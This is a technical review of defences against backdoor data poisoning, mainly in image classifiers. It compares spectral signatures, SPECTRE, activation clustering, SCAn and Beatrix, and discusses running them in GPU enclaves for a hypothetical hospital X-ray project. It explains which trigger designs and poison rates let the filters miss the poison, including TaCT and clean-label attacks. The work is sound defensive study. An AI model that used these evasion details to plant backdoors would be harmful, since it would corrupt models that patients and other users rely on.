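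After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data (2.6% against 1.1%). The filter missed only one poisoned image in that run, so the gap was probably ordinary variation between training runs. For one source and target pair, the rate stayed near 8%, but a clean network made the same mistake about as often. VGG gave similar results with 500 images.

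With 500 poisoned images, the algorithm as printed removes 750 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 15% of the whole set, and nearly all of them are clean. Accuracy on normal test images still remained between 92% and 93%. Deleting this much data could do more harm in a medical dataset, because a rare finding on a chest X-ray may appear in only a few dozen images, while each CIFAR-10 class has thousands of fairly similar ones.

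Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied class by merging cats and dogs into "pets" and hiding cars in it. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. This is encouraging for a mixed class such as "clear", but cats and dogs each made up half of the pets. The test did not include a small clean group, such as children among adult patients, which is a harder case because it looks more like poison.

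### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the original filter fails more often than these results suggest. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with trucks mislabelled as deer. Their simplest trigger was a single pixel, as in Tran and colleagues' paper. In a variant, the attacker splits the poisoned images into groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and uses all the pixels together at test time. Another attack overlays a faint wave pattern on the image. The table shows attack success rates after filtering with each method and retraining.

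| Trigger | Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, split | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, split | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Wave pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

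The row for 250 images and one pixel seems to contradict the 2018 paper, where the filter caught almost everything at that dose. The triggers probably explain much of the difference. Many of Tran and colleagues' random triggers were probably larger than one pixel, and they remarked that 250 images were not enough to plant their two hand-picked single-pixel backdoors reliably. Hayase and colleagues also calculate that random flips and crops during training can move a single pixel to 162 different positions, about 16% of the image, which makes it a less consistent trigger.

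At 125 poisoned images, filtering appears to have made the backdoor stronger. Hayase and colleagues point out that the filter was deleting clean deer images. Those deletions alone are unlikely to explain a rise of 20 percentage points, because they would raise the poison's share of the class only from about 2.4% to 2.5%. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of the rise may be chance.

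As in the stretched version of the ten X-rays, the filter fails because the clean images vary more along some unrelated direction than the variation the poison adds along its own, so v points along the unrelated direction. SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean examples spread equally in every direction. In the stretched example, whitening would shrink the body-size direction by a factor of three, restoring the original proportions, and P and Q would score highest again.

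The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of the whole class, poison included, shrinks the poison's direction along with the others. In the toy example, this would make the two directions exactly equal, so the poison would not stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, whose estimate of the clean average and covariance moves only slightly when an attacker controls a small fraction of the points. The estimator partly works by subtracting pairs of examples from each other, which cancels the unknown average and leaves only the covariance to estimate. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that the clean data has a bell-shaped distribution.

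The estimator needs on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the count of numbers representing each image and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. With d = 4,096 and ε = 5%, that is about 6.7 billion examples, and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. SPECTRE first projects the data onto its top k directions to reduce this number. If k is too small, the projection may drop the poison's direction, and if k is too large, it includes directions where the clean data are badly behaved. No fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 20, the filter caught 77% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. SPECTRE instead tries many values of k and keeps the one that makes the remaining outliers stand out most, which caught 98% on average and 87% in the worst case.

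Finally, SPECTRE changes the score. After whitening, the squared length of a representation counts every direction equally, while the original score counts only the direction with the most variance. Hayase and colleagues found that each score fails in some cases. With 62 poisoned images split over three pixels, the signal lay along one direction, and noise from the other directions hid it in the squared length. With 500 poisoned images and one pixel, the poison spread over many directions, and the one with the most variance was 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned averages. SPECTRE's score, adapted from earlier work on robust statistics, counts all the directions but gives more weight to those with more variance.

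With 125 images poisoned by a single-pixel trigger, the filter caught none without whitening, 51 with ordinary covariance whitening, and 124 with the robust version. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned deer images were correctly labeled as deer. The original filter missed all or nearly all of the poison in five of those attacks.

SPECTRE can also estimate the target class by selecting the class with the strongest signal. It selected the correct class in every experiment where the undefended attack succeeded more than a third of the time. For the hospitals, a correct estimate would save 2,250 pneumonia X-rays that the original algorithm deletes unnecessarily. However, the procedure always selects a class, even when all the data are clean, and it still needs a bound on the amount of poison.

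### What SPECTRE costs, and where it may fail

The original filter computes one direction per class, while SPECTRE repeats its robust estimation for each value of k and each class. If the hospitals tried every k up to 100 on both classes, they would run it 200 times. Hayase and colleagues report about 200 CPU-core hours for all the filters in all their experiments, compared with about 100 GPU hours for training and retraining. They do not break the figure down by filter, but SPECTRE probably accounts for most of it. In a GPU enclave, this code would run on the CPU inside the confidential VM, so the hospitals would need to plan for CPU time as well as GPU time.

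SPECTRE has less support from theory than from experiments. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves, for a simplified setting, that a training scheme which filters with SPECTRE prevents the model from learning the backdoor, and describes this as the first theoretical justification for defences of this kind. SPECTRE did less well in independent tests reported in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which applied it to data sets compressed into a small number of synthetic images. It separated the poison on SVHN (photographed house numbers) but not in a test on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image collection. Covariance is hard to estimate from such small sets, so these results may not predict how SPECTRE would perform on 30,000 X-rays, but Hayase and colleagues' own experiments are also limited,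 since they all used CIFAR-10 and the same 32-layer design.

Hayase and colleagues mention private data as an open problem, because their method needs access to the training set. An enclave solves the access problem, but it does not keep the filter from flagging small groups of unusual patients, and whitening may make that more likely. A robust estimator treats any small, distant cluster as contamination, whether or not an attacker put it there. If 3% of the "clear" X-rays come from children, the estimate of a typical clean image may leave them out, and whitening then magnifies whatever sets them apart. The filter could give them higher scores than the original algorithm would have.

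## Activation clustering: splitting each class in two

Spectral signatures ranks the images in a class, but the hospitals must choose how many to delete. In activation clustering, that number is the size of the cluster flagged as poison. The main difficulty is telling a poisoned class from a clean one, because the method splits both in two.

### The algorithm

Chen and colleagues begin with a preliminary model trained on all the data. The program then does the following:

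1. Run every example through the model and flatten the activations of the last hidden layer into one long list of numbers.
2. Sort these lists by class.
3. Within each class, reduce every list to ten numbers.
4. Run k-means with k = 2 on each class. This places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
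5. Apply a decision rule to the two clusters.

Step 3 reduces the number of dimensions because k-means uses only distances, and in thousands of dimensions most points are about equally far apart. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. It worked better than the more common principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Reducing to six or fourteen dimensions gave about the same results as ten. They chose k-means over three other clustering methods for its speed and accuracy.

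The published algorithm groups examples by the label the model predicts, not the label in the data set. If the preliminary model hasn't fully learned the trigger, it may still classify some poisoned X-rays as "pneumonia". The algorithm would then group them with real pneumonia cases, where nothing distinguishes them. Grouping by the data set's label avoids this.

### Why k-means always returns two clusters

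K-means reduces the total squared distance from each point to its centre. Two centres always fit at least as well as one, so the result can't show that a class is a single group.

For example, the ten X-rays from the spectral example have a total squared distance of 54 from their class average. K-means puts the eight clean images in one cluster and the two poisoned ones in the other, which lowers the total to 14. Without the poisoned images, the eight clean ones have a total of 12. The best split puts four images on each side and lowers the total to 7, even though there are no real groups to find.

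K-means can also pick the wrong split when poison is present, because it looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance from points to their cluster centres. Separating a poisoned fraction ε of the class, whose centre lies a distance Δ from the clean centre, lowers that average by ε(1 − ε)Δ². Cutting a bell-shaped clean class through the middle lowers it by about 0.64σ², where σ is the standard deviation along its widest direction. At the hospitals' 5% of the target class, separating the poison gives the larger reduction if Δ is more than about 3.7σ, but at 1% Δ must be more than about 8σ. This rough calculation assumes that the reduction to ten numbers preserves distances, as PCA does for the directions it keeps.

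### Three decision rules

Suppose k-means splits the hospitals' 30,000 "clear" X-rays into 28,480 and 1,520, and the 20,000 "pneumonia" X-rays into 11,400 and 8,600.

**Relative size.** Chen and colleagues found that clean classes tend to split roughly in half, while poison usually ends up in a small separate cluster. If the hospitals believe that no attacker could poison more than 10% of a class, the program flags any cluster that holds 10% of its class or less. It flags the cluster of 1,520 images, which is 5.1% of its class, but not the cluster of 8,600, which is 43% of its class. The rule takes very little compute because the program only counts images.

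The **silhouette score** measures how cleanly a class divides. For each image, the program computes (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and b is the average distance to the images in the other cluster. An image with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. The average over the ten X-rays is 0.63, and it falls to 0.26 for the eight clean ones split four and four. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 on real data, and treat the smaller cluster as poison if the class scores above it. For the "clear" class, the program would need about 450 million distances between lists of ten numbers, which is a small job for a GPU.

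**Exclusionary reclassification** trains a new model without the suspect cluster, then uses it to label the excluded images. The score is the number of images that keep their original label divided by the number that get the most common other label. If the score is below 1, the cluster counts as poison. For example, if the new model labels 1,470 of the 1,520 images originally marked "clear" as "pneumonia" and 50 as "clear", the score is 0.03. If it labels 7,700 of the 8,600 excluded pneumonia images as "pneumonia" and 900 as "clear", the score is 8.6.

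Reclassification takes a full training run, but the hospitals can often use the resulting model. If the program excludes only the 1,520 images and the test shows they are poison, the new model has trained on exactly the filtered data and can serve as the final model. This would not work if the program also excluded the 8,600, so it makes sense to use the size rule to choose which clusters to test.

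The rule also assumes that the poison carries wrong labels. A new model would probably classify clean-label poison as "clear" again, and the cluster would pass as legitimate.

### The 2018 experiments

Chen and colleagues poisoned handwritten digits as well as the stop signs with sticky notes and the signed film reviews. They inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each poisoned digit and relabelled it as the next one up.

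Poison made up 10%, 15% or 33% of the target class for the digits, 15% or 33% for the signs and 10% for the reviews. The clusters matched the poison almost exactly in every test, with perfect scores on the signs and reviews. The lowest poison rate tested was 10%, twice the rate in the hospitals' data.

They then tested whether a class containing several kinds of example would split by kind instead of into poisoned and clean examples. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, "7+", and poisoned it with 6s, or with a mixture of 4s, 5s and 6s. They also used 7+ as the source of the poison, and put altered stop signs and speed limit signs into the "warning" class, which includes signs as varied as pedestrian crossings and road dips. Clustering was at least 99.9% accurate in all five tests.

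Their explanation is that training makes the model distinguish a 6 from a 7+ but not a 7 from an 8, so the differences within 7+ stay small inside the network. Like the "pets" test of spectral signatures, this is only weak evidence about a small group of unusual patients. The three digits made up similar shares of 7+, and the poison was 15% of the class in the only 7+ test for which they report a poison rate.

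The decision rules were less reliable than the clustering. The table gives six of the ten classes on which Chen and colleagues compared them.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean | Reclassification score, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.5 |
| Digit 5 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0 / 9.4 |
| Digits 7+ | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.7 |
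| Speed limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.5 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.8 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

A size threshold would have to fall between 29%, the smaller cluster's share of the poisoned warning signs, and 30%, its share of the clean digit 4s. No silhouette-score threshold works, because the warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. Reclassification separated poisoned from clean classes in every case, and Chen and colleagues recommend it.

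The hospitals should expect clean clusters to score closer to the poison threshold. When Chen and colleagues left a cluster of clean 5s out of training, the new model classified only 57% of them as 5s, but the cluster still scored 9.4 because the errors were spread over many other digits. If the only classes were "clear" and "pneumonia", the other 43% would all fall in one class and the score would be 1.3. A clean cluster that the new model classified slightly less accurately would look like poison.

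### SCAn: comparing each class with the others

Activation clustering looks at one class at a time, and an attacker can exploit this. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack called TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from one source class. The attacker adds ordinary poison and some cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model then has to combine the trigger with the normal features of the image, which makes the poisoned and clean representations more similar.

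SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyzer, treats each representation as the sum of an identity, shared by the whole class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose, which follows the same distribution in every class. It estimates the spread of that variation from clean images. For each class, it then uses this spread to fit one model with one centre and another with two, and measures how much better the second fits. Two centres fit clean classes slightly better too, so SCAn flags a class only if its improvement is much larger than those of the other classes.

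Unlike activation clustering, SCAn compares each class with the others, but this comparison fails on the hospitals' data. SCAn takes the median improvement across classes, divides each class's distance from it by 1.48 times the typical distance, and flags any class that scores above 7.39. With two classes, the median lies exactly halfway between them, so both always score 0.67 and SCAn can never flag either. The hospitals would need an absolute threshold, set on public X-rays beforehand, or a finer set of labels. SCAn also assumes that every class varies in the same way, which is doubtful for healthy lungs and lungs with pneumonia.

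### Beatrix: looking at how features move together

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses triggers that differ from image to image. With such triggers, poisoned and clean images may have nearly the same average representation, and SCAn relies on those averages being different. Ma, Wang and colleagues also tested SCAn's assumption that representations follow a bell curve and found that about 60% of the features did not.

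Beatrix measures which features are active together. Suppose two features each average 1 in both clean and poisoned images. In clean images one is high when the other is low, while in poisoned images they rise and fall together, so their product is higher on average in the poisoned images. For each image, Beatrix multiplies every pair of channels in a layer, then repeats this with the activations raised to higher powers. A layer with 512 channels and four powers gives 525,312 numbers per image.

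For each of these numbers, the program takes the median over clean images of the class and allows a band of ten times the typical deviation around it. An image's score is how far, on average, its numbers fall outside their bands. The program sets the cutoff by scoring held-out clean images, for instance so that 95% of them pass. A further test compares the flagged and unflagged images in each class to decide which classes the attacker targeted. It uses the same median rule as SCAn and has the same problem with two classes, but the hospitals could use the image scores without this test.

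### Where the clean images would come from

Unlike the original activation clustering, both successors need images known to be clean. Tang and colleagues used 10% of the data in their main experiments but found that 0.3% was enough, which would be 150 of the hospitals' X-rays. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives SCAn's default as ten images per class. Ma and colleagues used 30 per class and could still identify the target class with eight.

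An enclave may have no clean reference data. Public X-rays are clean enough, but they come from other scanners and patients, so a filter calibrated on them could flag a whole hospital's data as abnormal. A trusted radiologist could vet a sample at each hospital if the hospital's rules allow it, though some triggers are invisible to the eye.

The hospitals may be able to use a random sample of the suspect data as reference images. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the reference images in each class were poisoned, and Beatrix when up to five of its 30 were. If 5% of the target class is poisoned, a random sample of 30 "clear" X-rays would contain more than five poisoned ones about once in 300 draws. Sampling this way fails if the attacker has poisoned much more of the class than the hospitals suppose, and the researchers measured these tolerances on their own attacks.

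### Independent comparisons

Recent benchmarks often leave out the 2018 filters. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, compared a new detector with eight others, including SCAn, Beatrix and SPECTRE, but not with spectral signatures or activation clustering. They report that the new detector caught over 99.5% of the poison on average, with fewer than 2% false positives, given 30 clean images per class.

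*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) is the closest match to the hospitals' problem. Tamang tested both filters on 4,708 small chest X-rays, using the same attack as in the hospitals' case, where pneumonia images have a bright square in the corner and are relabelled as normal. Tamang also tested the filters on CIFAR-10, ran each setting with five seeds, and flagged a cluster if it held at most 35% of its class.

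The table combines these results with two older tests of activation clustering. The TaCT rows come from Tang and colleagues, who fixed the detection rate at 95%, and the rows with a different trigger on each image come from Ma and colleagues. Those four rows count infected classes, not images. The spectral column gives the chance that a poisoned image outranks a clean one. The first figure is the one Tamang reports for the whole set, and the second is calculated from it for the target class alone.

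| Data and attack | Poison rate, whole set / target class | Clustering: poison caught | Clustering: false positives | Spectral ranking, whole set / target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, none | 0% | – | 0% of images | – |
| Chest X-rays, patch | 1% / 4% | 99.6% of images | not reported | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays, patch | 5% / 16% | 99.8% of images | 0% (one run) | 0.94 / 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays, patch | 10% / 28% | 99.5% of images | 0% | 0.89 / 0.99 |
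| CIFAR-10, none | 0% | – | 0% in three runs; 3.0% and 3.5% in two | – |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 1% / 9% | 91.6% of images | not reported | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 5% / 33% | 96.0% of images | not reported | 0.81 / 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 10% / 50% | 0% of images | 0% | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Traffic signs, TaCT | 2% of whole set | 95% of classes | 77.5% of classes | – |
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 2% of whole set | 95% of classes | 21.1% of classes | – |
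| Traffic signs, trigger differs per image | 10% of whole set | 74.4% of classes | 28% of classes (calculated) | – |
| CIFAR-10, trigger differs per image | 10% of whole set | 80.0% of classes | 22% of classes (calculated) | – |

On the X-rays, spectral signatures ranked the poisoned images nearly perfectly within the target class at every poison rate. Tamang's pooled figure falls as the rate rises because he converted each image's score to a percentile within its class before pooling the classes, so the most unusual pneumonia image ranks as high as the most obvious poison. At 5%, the 235 poisoned images could fill the top 16% of their class and the pooled figure would still be only 0.94, which is what he measured.

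Both filters failed on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, even though the attack worked 97% of the time. Poison made up half of the target class, so a poisoned cluster was unlikely to fall under activation clustering's 35% limit, and the program flagged nothing. Tamang does not explain why the spectral filter failed, but the scoring rule is probably the cause. When half of a class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so squared distances from it are about the same for both. The hospitals are far from this level of poisoning unless an attacker controls most of a rare class.

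False alarms on clean data are a more practical worry. In two of the five clean CIFAR-10 runs, the program flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, and Tamang could not explain why. Those counts would match single clusters holding 35% and 30% of a class, close to the most uneven clean splits that Chen and colleagues saw. A limit of 20% would have prevented both false alarms and would still catch poison at the hospitals' rate.

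The X-ray results are the best evidence that activation clustering could work for the hospitals, since it caught 99.6% of the poison when poison made up 4% of the target class. But they come from a single-author preprint that used images 28 pixels wide and a solid white square, a trigger any network learns easily. Activation clustering does much worse on stealthier triggers, as the lower rows of the table show.

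The filters can also fail outside images. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested both on spoken commands, and the attack success rate stayed above 99% after either filter. Going by the order in the table's caption, activation clustering removed 4% of the poisoned recordings and 24% of the clean ones, while spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones. The poison that spectral signatures missed was enough to keep the backdoor working. The final model's ordinary accuracy was 71% after spectral signatures and 85% after activation clustering.

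## Fitting the model, data and activations into enclave memory

Both filters need the preliminary model, the images and a representation of every image inside the enclave, though not all at once. This was barely possible in 2018, when the filters appeared. Intel's SGX, the best-known enclave technology of the time, lets a program set aside memory that even the operating system cannot read, but early versions had only 128 MB of protected physical memory. Representations of the hospitals' 50,000 X-rays, at 512 numbers each, would have filled most of that. Training ResNet-18, a small image network with about 11 million weights, would have filled all of it, because training usually stores each weight, its gradient and a running average of past gradients, which take up about 130 MB before the program loads an image.

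An SGX enclave could grow beyond 128 MB by swapping encrypted pages to ordinary memory, but the swapping was slow, and programs inside the enclave could not use a GPU.

### CalTrain: splitting the network across the boundary

Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, worked around both limits by keeping only part of the network in the enclave. (Zhongshu Gu also led the later study of NVIDIA's design.) As in the hospitals' case, contributors send encrypted images and release the keys after attestation. The enclave discards any file that does not carry a valid authentication code from a registered contributor. This stops an outsider from slipping in poison, but not a compromised annotator at a registered hospital. Training then goes as follows:

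1. The enclave decrypts a batch of images, applies random augmentation and runs the first few layers.
2. It passes the output of those layers to ordinary memory, where the remaining layers finish the calculation.
3. The error signal travels back through the outer layers and into the enclave, which updates its own layers.

The outer layers could run on a GPU, but the host can see whatever leaves the enclave. To choose where to split the network, Gu and colleagues turned each layer's output into images and gave them to a separate, well-trained classifier. If the classifier responded to them much as it did to the original photograph, the output still revealed the content. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the outputs of the first three layers revealed the content in all twelve epochs, so the best split was after the fourth layer. The test shows only that one ready-made classifier could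 not recognise the images. An attacker might do better by training a network specifically to reverse those layers, and a contributor who colluded with the server's operator would have the layers to train it on. CalTrain's contributors also send their labels unencrypted, which in the hospitals' case would reveal each patient's diagnosis.

The split did not affect accuracy. A 10-layer network reached 77% on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer one 83%, the same as networks trained without protection. Each epoch took 6% longer with two convolutional layers inside the enclave, 8.1% longer at the recommended split, and 22% longer with all ten. The overhead was small partly because the baseline ran on an ordinary CPU, and giving up a GPU to use SGX would have slowed training far more. The test machine had a desktop-class Intel processor and 16 GB of memory, and its description lists no GPU. Gu and colleagues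 suspect that the overhead arose because a compiler option for faster arithmetic had no effect inside the enclave.

CalTrain also keeps a record for tracing poison to its source. After training, a second enclave loads the whole network, runs every training image through it once and stores four items per image:

- a fingerprint, which is the normalised output of the layer just before the classification
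- the label
- the contributor
- a hash of the image

The fingerprint is the same kind of representation that the 2018 filters use, but CalTrain uses it later, when somebody notices a wrong prediction. The program computes the fingerprint of the misclassified input and looks for the closest training fingerprints with the same label. The contributors of the matching images must hand over the originals, and the hashes show whether anyone has swapped them.

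To test this, Gu and colleagues obtained a face recognition model that already contained a backdoor, together with its poisoned training data, from the inventors of the attack. The model identified any face with a small stamp in the corner as the actor A.J. Buckley. When the researchers plotted the fingerprints, the stamped test faces overlapped with the poisoned training images and lay apart from the genuine photographs of Buckley. They also showed the nine closest training images for each of three test photographs. For a stamped photograph of Ridley Scott, all nine were poisoned. For Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine included poisoned images and three photographs of women mislabelled as Buckley. For Buckley himself, all nine were genuine photographs, as expected for a correct prediction. When the researchers checked the 1,000 original "Buckley" images by hand, 24.3% were clearly mislabelled,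 49.7% were correct, and the links to the rest were dead.

These examples suggest that poison and mislabelled images both show up in the representations, but Gu and colleagues give no overall detection rate. They trained the backdoored model outside CalTrain and, because of an Intel licensing problem, assumed that attestation had taken place. The method also works only after the model has made a wrong prediction, and only if contributors will open their files. A filter that runs before training has neither requirement. The record would still be small. For the hospitals, a 32-byte hash and a contributor number for each X-ray would add less than 2 MB.

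### CrowdGuard and later systems

In federated learning, each contributor trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the updated weights to a server, which averages them. The training data never enters a shared enclave, so its size matters less, but a malicious contributor can send a backdoored model. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, use enclaves to check the models:

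1. The server's enclave sends all the contributors' models to an enclave at each contributor.
2. Each enclave runs its own contributor's images through every model and records the output of every layer. It measures how far each model has moved from the shared one, using the contributor's own model as the reference.
3. It reduces these measurements to one number per model and tests whether the numbers spread evenly on both sides of their median. If they don't, it splits the models into two clusters, drops the smaller one and repeats the test.
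4. Each enclave votes on which models to reject. The server clusters the votes too, because a malicious contributor can feed its own enclave false data.

The third step resembles activation clustering, but it clusters models instead of images and tests whether anything is wrong before each split. CrowdGuard correctly identified every poisoned and clean model in nearly all experiments, which used CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits and had up to 49% malicious contributors. It failed only in the first round of training from random weights, when it accepted every model, but the backdoor did not take hold in that round.

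With 20 models, each check took 29.5 seconds in an SGX enclave, 18.1 seconds on the same CPU without one and 12.8 seconds with an unprotected GPU. The server used a newer generation of SGX and set aside 128 GB as protected memory, about a thousand times the old limit, which removed the memory problem. The enclave still took 1.6 times as long as the plain CPU, and most of the extra time went to running the images through the models.

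CrowdGuard would suit the hospitals poorly because it accepts or rejects whole models. Rejecting the poisoned hospital's model would exclude the 1,500 bad X-rays but also lose what the model had learned from 8,500 good ones. CrowdGuard also assumes that most contributors are honest, so at most two of the five hospitals could be bad. The same applies to Krum, an older rule that selects the update closest to the others. *FLAIRS* (2023), a design for federated learning on reprogrammable chips, mentions that others have run Krum in enclaves. In Rieger and colleagues' comparison, where contributors held very different data, Krum failed to stop the backdoor.

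Some newer systems train on confidential GPUs but leave poison detection to other work. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, describe Citadel++, which can use H100s in confidential mode and adds noise to protect individual records. They assume that somebody can check inside enclaves whether the data is trustworthy, and cite other work for this. The 2018 spectral and clustering filters would also be awkward to add to their design, because these filters compare the representations of a whole class, while Citadel++ keeps each data owner's records in a separate enclave and lets only noisy model updates leave it. No published system seems to filter individual poisoned examples inside a GPU enclave.

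### What fits today

A confidential VM's memory is limited by what the operator assigns, since it has no small protected pool like that of early SGX. In their later study of NVIDIA's design, Gu and colleagues gave each test VM 64 GB of memory and one H100 with 80 GB of its own.

Almost all of the GPU's memory is also available. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report 183 GB of usable memory on a B200. Confidential mode reserves 700 MB, about 0.4%, regardless of job size. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but they compared the same machine with confidential mode on and off.

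CPU memory is more likely to run out, because the data set is loaded there first. An X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels at two bytes per pixel takes 8 MB, so 50,000 of them take 400 GB, too much for a 64 GB VM. The program can leave the encrypted files on disk, decrypt a batch at a time, shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels and keep only the small copies, which take 2.5 GB at one byte per pixel. It should shrink the images in the same way for the preliminary and final models. Otherwise a small mark might disappear from the images the filter uses but remain in those the final model trains on.

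Existing data-loading code may also need changes. According to NVIDIA (2025), a program in confidential mode cannot register ordinary CPU memory it already holds for direct transfers to the GPU, a common way to speed up loading from large files. NVIDIA also warns that its image-processing library might not work. The engineer should find such failures in the rehearsal on public X-rays, before the hospitals release their keys.

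Using several GPUs in one confidential VM is possible only in some configurations:

| GPU | One GPU in a VM | Several GPUs in a VM |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Yes | All eight on a server, with unencrypted NVLink traffic |
| B200 | Yes | Yes, with encrypted NVLink traffic |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Yes | No |

The B200 row has changed since August 2025, when NVIDIA's release notes allowed only one B200 per VM and called the limit temporary. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists multi-GPU B200 configurations, and Asad and Grunseid ran eight B200s in one confidential VM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* extends the claim to whole racks of its newer Rubin GPUs, though that is a marketing page and not a measurement.

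Whether confidential VMs can share a server depends on the software. The August 2025 release lets several run on the same machine with one GPU each. NVIDIA's setup for confidential containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, requires assigning all of a server's GPUs to a single VM. With that setup on an eight-GPU server, the hospitals would have to take all eight GPUs for a job that needs one.

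Training a language model at full precision with the Adam optimiser takes 16 bytes of memory per weight: four for the weight, four for its gradient and eight for two running averages. A model with seven billion weights therefore needs about 112 GB, which exceeds an H100's memory but fits on a B200. A team with only H100s would need either a lower-memory training method or the eight-GPU mode, whose links are unencrypted. The filter does not add to this peak, because the program can delete the gradients and running averages before extracting representations.

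### How large the representations are

The size of the representations is the number of examples times the values stored per example times the bytes per value. The fourth and fifth rows use a width common among language models with about seven billion weights.

| Data | Numbers per example | Bytes per number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 X-rays, averaged over positions | 512 | 4 | 102 MB |
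| 50,000 X-rays, every position kept | 25,088 | 4 | 5.0 GB |
| 1.28 million images | 2,048 | 4 | 10.5 GB |
| 1 million texts, one list per text | 4,096 | 2 | 8.2 GB |
| 1 million texts, one list for each of 512 tokens | 2,097,152 | 2 | 4.2 TB |

The hospitals' table would take up about 0.1% of an H100's memory. Only the last row is too large to fit, as it would fill 52 H100s or 23 B200s. Keeping a representation for each token (a word or piece of a word that a language model processes) multiplies the storage by the length of the text.

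Later steps can use more memory than the representations do. For the silhouette score, a full table of pairwise distances would take 3.6 GB for the 30,000 "clear" X-rays and 1 TB for a class of 500,000 texts. The program can get the same score without storing the table by computing the distances in blocks and keeping two running totals per example, one for each cluster. Beatrix computes 525,312 numbers per image, which would take 105 GB for the hospitals' data. It needs to store these numbers only for its clean reference images, which take 63 MB for 30 images, and can then score the other images one batch at a time.

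### Shrinking the job

The program can shrink the job further in five ways. The losses given here come from arithmetic, not from tests of either filter.

**Running covariance.** Spectral signatures needs the direction in which a class's representations vary most, and the program can find it without storing the representations. For each class, it keeps a count, the sum of the representations, and the sum of the products of every pair of features, including each feature with itself. In the earlier example of ten X-rays with two numbers each, the sums are 6 and 8, and the sums of products are 24.72, 24.96 and 39.28. Subtracting ten times the corresponding products of the averages, 0.6 and 0.8, gives 21.12, 20.16 and 32.88, the entries of the matrix MᵀM. With two features, the program stores six numbers per class, regardless of how many X-rays the class contains.

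This method gives the same answer as the full table, apart from rounding, but the program must run the images through the model a second time to score them. It saves memory only when a class has more examples than features. With 4,096 features, the matrix takes 67 MB at four bytes a number, while the full table for a million texts takes gigabytes. With 1.28 million images spread evenly over 1,000 classes, there are 2,048 features but only 1,280 images per class. The matrices for all the classes would take 16.8 GB, more than the 10.5 GB of representations they replace. In that case the program should keep the representations or handle a few classes at a time.

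With very long representations, the covariance matrix becomes too large. It would take 2.5 GB per class for the X-rays with every position kept, and 17.6 TB for the texts with every token kept. Randomised SVD finds the leading directions approximately, without computing the covariance. To find ten directions, the program might draw 20 random ones and multiply the centred representations by them, which gives 20 columns with one number per example in each. These columns mostly capture the directions of greatest variation. The program makes them perpendicular to one another, projects the data onto them and decomposes the small matrix that results.

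The answer is approximate, and extra rounds of multiplication improve it. With a single starting direction, each round multiplies the error by the square of the ratio of the second singular value to the first. With the singular values Tran and colleagues measured, each round leaves about 30% of the error for the cats with mislabelled cars, 56% for the birds with mislabelled planes and 87% for clean birds. The method is therefore least accurate when no direction stands out, though starting from 20 directions makes the error shrink faster. In a clean class, the inaccuracy does little harm, because the filter would delete clean images anyway. When poison is rare, however, its direction may barely stand out, and a poor approximation could miss it.

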